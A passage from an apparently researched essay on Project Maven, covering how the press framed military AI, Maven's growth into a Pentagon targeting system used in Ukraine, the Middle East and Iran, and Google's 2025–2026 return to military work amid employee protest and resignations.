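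The following year, the wording of an Army programme's announcement drew the kind of headlines that Maven had mostly escaped. The Army named the programme ATLAS, for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, and asked companies for technology that would let combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster. The news site Quartz wrote of "AI-powered killing machines". Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* explains that the military uses "lethality" for anything that makes a weapon more effective, and that the Army intended a person to make every decision to fire. Within hours of the announcement, Shanahan, Maven's former director, had tried to get the Army to head off a "firestorm". The Army later changed the wording of the notice but not the programme.

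### How often the press wrote about killer robots

In *Contending Frames*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles that US news sources published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and used lists of search terms to count four "frames", or ways of telling a story about AI: a competition, an economic gold rush, a world without work, and killer robots.

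The killer-robots frame was the rarest. It appeared in 480 articles, or about one in every 260 that mentioned AI, compared with 1,702 for the competition frame. As a share of AI coverage, it peaked in 2015, when campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were especially active. The researchers noticed another rise in 2017, which they thought might reflect *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones that went viral that year. By 2020 the frame appeared in 0.2% of AI articles.

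These figures make the frame look rarer than it was in ordinary journalism, because three press-release services supplied about 43% of the AI articles, and companies seldom mention killer robots in press releases. The New York Times published roughly 3,800 of the AI articles, about 3% of the total. It used the frame in 121 of them, or about 3% of its own AI articles, which is eight times the rate in the whole collection.

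The search terms also missed some articles. In a sample of 250, the researchers found "only six" that should have counted under one of the four frames. If the sample came from the roughly 122,000 articles without a frame, the search would have missed about 2,900, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but even doubling the killer-robots count would leave it below 1% of AI coverage.

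The killer-robots articles named Google more often than any other organisation. This may partly reflect Maven, and the researchers cite a 2019 Guardian story about Laura Nolan's warnings as an example of the frame. But the competition articles also named Google most often, so it may have been the company journalists mentioned most when writing about AI. The study does not examine Maven or the protest separately.

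The report also does not count references to Skynet, which is not among its listed search terms. The researchers left out "terminator" as a search term because it brought in too many irrelevant articles. The word still appeared in 71 of the 480 articles they found about killer robots, or about 15%.

### Whether the films mislead people

Some writers, as New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* does, blame activists for the film references in the debate over autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the campaign against these weapons, argued the reverse in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). Journalists were using Terminator references by 2007, she wrote, six years before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. Humanitarian groups had at first refused to take up the issue because they feared people would dismiss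 it as science fiction. At a United Nations meeting in May 2014, the speakers who mentioned science fiction were supporters of the weapons who wanted to portray their critics as hysterical.

Carpenter's account of the campaigners has a weak point, since they chose the name "killer robots" to attract attention. But the Maven episode fits it. A reporter, some humorists and a few partisan sites brought in the films, and Allen mentioned them to reject the comparison, but the employees' letter did not mention them. Carpenter points out that editors, rather than authors, usually choose headlines and pictures. Even the Breaking Defense article that corrected the ATLAS story opened with a film still and the caption "No, the US Army is not building this."

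She and Kevin Young also tested whether the films affect opinion. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that science fiction would be on their minds. The two wrote for Good Authority that neither this reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" significantly changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just answered the film questions.

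The researchers controlled the order of the questions but not what people had watched, so heavy viewers may have differed in other ways. Still, the results count against the idea that the *Terminator* films explain why most Americans dislike autonomous weapons. In Carpenter's earlier account of the survey evidence, most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgment and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. The academics who wrote to Google made similar arguments.

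Another criticism is that the films direct attention to the wrong technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* notes that defence officials use these references too, and argues that images of Terminators may hide more mundane uses of AI, including data processing and decision support. Maven was that kind of system. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) cites research that raises a second concern, that stories about superintelligent machines leave out the officials and companies that decide to build real systems. The Google employees were protesting against decisions of that kind.

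Carpenter and Young's experiment does not refute this criticism, because it measured whether people approved of autonomous weapons, not whether they understood what the military was already using. Bode and colleagues came closer to testing the criticism when they surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022 to 2023. They found that people knew little about military AI, viewed it rather negatively and mostly wanted regulation. But they did not design the survey to identify causes, so it cannot show whether films, secrecy or lack of interest had left people uninformed.

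## What became of Maven and of Google's pledge, 2019 to 2026

Google left Project Maven in 2019, but its algorithms stayed in use. According to Kraus, another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The Intercept (2019) had obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, repeated that Google would not renew the contract but seemed to hedge on whether it would cut all ties with Maven.

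Cukor still needed someone to build the digital map he had wanted from Google. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse data and not just make what she called a "fancy user interface". The company developed a pilot over about six months, in competition with other companies, and the pilot became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He disputes this, and Manson's understanding is that nobody ever upheld the accusation.

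### How a detection becomes a strike

Maven's software in 2017 drew boxes on drone video, while the later Maven Smart System gathers detections from many sources onto one map. By 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data streams. Its sources can include satellite images, radar, infrared sensors and the locations of intercepted communications.

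Suppose a satellite photographs a tank and an object detector finds it. The system marks the tank with a yellow box as a potential target. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In the system's Target Workbench, an operator approves or rejects the target and ranks it against others. The software compares the available weapons by distance, flying time and load, and recommends which to use. Once a person has decided to strike, the system can send the order as a digital message to the artillery's fire-control software or to an air operations centre. At a 2026 demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, used the words "Left click, right click, left click" to describe selecting a target.

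Military planners divide this process into six steps: identifying a target, locating it, checking that it is lawful, prioritizing it, assigning a weapon and firing. By 2024 Maven could perform four of them. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 gives a similar count. She told Hendrix that people had been involved at six points in the decision, and that under Maven, computers were replacing them at three and reducing them to supervisors at a fourth. A person still made the final decision to strike, and the commander was still responsible for it.

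In the first exercise, at Fort Bragg in 2020, an algorithm found a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target, and the system signalled a rocket launcher to hit it. The process took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By 2024 it took less than a minute.

That comparison exaggerates what the algorithms contributed, since a first trial of newly connected equipment is bound to be slow. In 2024 Manson reported a more useful estimate from a senior targeting officer, who said he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. The saving in staff was much larger. The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that did most of the testing, used about 20 people to match the efficiency of a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

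### Maven at war

Maven's breakthrough came during the war in Ukraine. From the spring of 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was choosing targets in a war it had not joined. According to Kraus, the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The locations were suggestions, so these figures do not show how many places Ukraine attacked.

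In February 2024 US forces used Maven to narrow down targets for their own bombing. Central Command said the system had contributed to more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria and had helped find rocket launchers in Yemen.

The largest figure comes from the 2026 war with Iran, when US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, then using Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested, located and prioritised targets. But Manson cautioned in her interview with Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". She is right to be careful, because the 2003 targeting cell shows that a large enough staff can work through targets quickly without Maven, and a military can prepare its first-day target list long before a war begins.

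The evidence that AI saved time is better. Central Command said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days, sometimes to seconds. By early April it had reported more than 12,000 targets struck. Manson pointed out that the United States had still not achieved its stated aims in Iran, and cited former defence secretary Jim Mattis's remark that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy.

Meanwhile Maven had become ordinary military equipment. A five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised its spending ceiling for the system from $480 million to $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version. By March 2026 close to 25,000 US personnel were using Maven. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands that October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine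 Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

*Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for the system in November. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the price as $300 million. That is more than the $250 million a year that Google had once hoped to earn from its Pentagon work.

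### The fears of 2018 against the record

Manson told Hendrix that while Cukor ran Maven, he would come home and say that people were accusing him of trying to build Skynet. His wife, Kirsten, had a different worry, which was much closer to the Google employees' fears. She half joked that she might end up like the widow of the Winchester rifle family, who, according to legend, was haunted by the people the rifles had killed.

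The protesters had warned that the Pentagon could easily use Google's software to help with strikes once it had been delivered. Maven did become a targeting system, although by then it no longer used Google's algorithms. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early work for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, Kraus reports. A weapons system need not be an autonomous weapon, and a person must still approve a strike made with Maven. But Donahue's description differs greatly from Google's in 2018, when the company called the tool "non-offensive".

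The academics had predicted that commanders would reduce human review as they came to trust the software. One officer described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Agreeing that a shape is a tank is different from ordering a strike on it, so his account does not show that he approved strikes without thinking. Still, every later decision depends on that identification. An officer who handles 80 targets an hour has 45 seconds for each, including any time needed to resolve doubts about what the software has found.

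Human approval is therefore a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to say no. Manson told Hendrix that judging this would require the military to disclose how long each decision takes and how many sources its staff use to check a target. She also reported an argument in Maven's favour, that the system tags every piece of data, which could help investigators trace how a mistake happened.

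The move to autonomous weapons, which the academics called "just a short step", has been slower than they expected. The Pentagon tried to put Maven's algorithms on cheap sea drones to recognise Chinese warships. Spray on the camera lens sometimes made the software lose track of a ship. Engineers also had trouble fitting the algorithms to the manufacturers' drones, and the manufacturers preferred their own software. Other military projects have gone further, and Kraus mentions work on an aerial drone that selects and fires at targets at sea. Donahue expects Maven to follow, saying that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated."

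Maven has also become a broader surveillance tool, as the employees feared. In Ukraine it took in social media posts, including geotagged videos of explosions, and the Americans used some of these to judge whether local people were losing the will to fight. US Customs and Border Protection used Maven in September 2025 to detect people crossing the southern border. Both uses go well beyond counting vehicles in drone footage, though neither amounts to the household timelines that Laura Nolan remembered people discussing at Google.

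Manson told Hendrix that the campaigners had "well-founded concerns" about what Maven's team set out to do, and her reporting supports this. The campaigners' fears about targeting and surveillance largely came true, though Kraus writes that Maven still keeps a human in the loop. He adds that it has narrowed the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting by giving people a smaller part in the process.

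### The Kabul strike

Some of Maven's supporters think the protest led to deaths. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians. In a LinkedIn post that Kraus quotes, a member of Maven's team blamed Google's resistance and asserted that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the effort to use AI on drone camera feeds.

The timing makes this hard to believe. Maven's team kept using Google's algorithms until early 2020, and Microsoft and Amazon were willing to work on Maven too. The military used Maven to display aircraft movements and threats during the Kabul evacuation, though Kraus notes that it played no part in the strike. Google's exit may have slowed Maven, but many military users had also been reluctant to adopt it.

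It is also unclear whether object detection would have prevented the mistake. The Pentagon later admitted that it had taken an aid worker for a militant with explosives in his car. As with the signature strikes that the academics criticised, accurate labels would not have corrected that belief. The best argument for the claim is that a detector might have spotted children near the car, but nobody can know whether it would have, or whether the crew would then have stopped.

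One Google engineer who opposed Maven complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus answers that AI could spot civilians whom human observers miss. But he acknowledges the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

### Google returns to the Pentagon

By November 2021, Google was seeking military business again. Fortune (2021) reported that it wanted part of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that the 2018 protesters had caught Google's leaders "flat-footed" and suggested that the leaders were now better prepared.

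In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the explicit pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. That July the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, about 22 times the value of the Maven pilot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received contracts with the same ceiling.

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". This includes mission planning and weapons targeting, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

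The agreement says that Google's AI "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that these words place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, said Google would have to remove any safety filter that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He considered the terms more permissive than OpenAI's, but noted that OpenAI had published less of its contract.

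Google would also have little way to check what the Pentagon did. The Next Web argued that on classified networks the company must rely on assurances from the Pentagon's leaders. Manson told Hendrix that AI companies can never know exactly how the military has used their tools in secret.

A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone. He was more worried about the precedent, since it would be hard to tighten such terms once the models improved.

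### A smaller protest

On 27 April 2026, before Google signed the agreement, more than 600 employees tried to stop it by sending Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified military work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Like the employees who signed the 2018 letter, they objected to what people might do with AI and to the errors it might make on their behalf.

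Google went ahead. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, the DeepMind researcher told Nolan, compared with nearly 5,000 in 2018.

Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that employees now have less influence because layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened their position and executives think AI may even replace engineers. Another reason, she said, is that technology workers were never well organised, because companies had usually treated them well. She also said that Google had learned from Maven and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Those lists had helped spread the news of Maven in 2018, but in 2026 the DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly announced it to them.

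The consequences of refusing had also become more serious. In 2018 Google could give up a $9 million pilot and keep its other business. In 2026 Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful purpose" terms, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that it was doing nothing unusual and that refusing would endanger the company.

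Google also defended the work on principle, telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Walker, by then Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, a news brief citing the Financial Times. That is a serious argument for working with the Pentagon, but it does not explain why Google had to accept such weak limits.

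Protest could still have some effect elsewhere. After employees objected to OpenAI's agreement and customers boycotted ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement drew less attention, even among Google staff.

Several employees left, including René Mayrhofer, a principal engineer in Android security. In a farewell note on 18 May, he wrote that he was a pacifist and would not work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. He also objected to Google's retreat from its climate goals, according to TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships*.

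Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Kanchwala reported in July, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, that Turner resigned because he thought it lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that senior managers had insisted Google would not cave, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the AI Principles "haven't changed". Google revised the principles in February 2025, so their wording could have been unchanged only since then.

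Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement and formally resigned on 20 October. She also objected to Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with Israel that Google shares with Amazon. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her objection to what Google was already doing with the motive of other researchers, who had quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. Liguori told Biddle that military AI "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

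She spoke publicly despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, Breese reported, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticised it after leaving.
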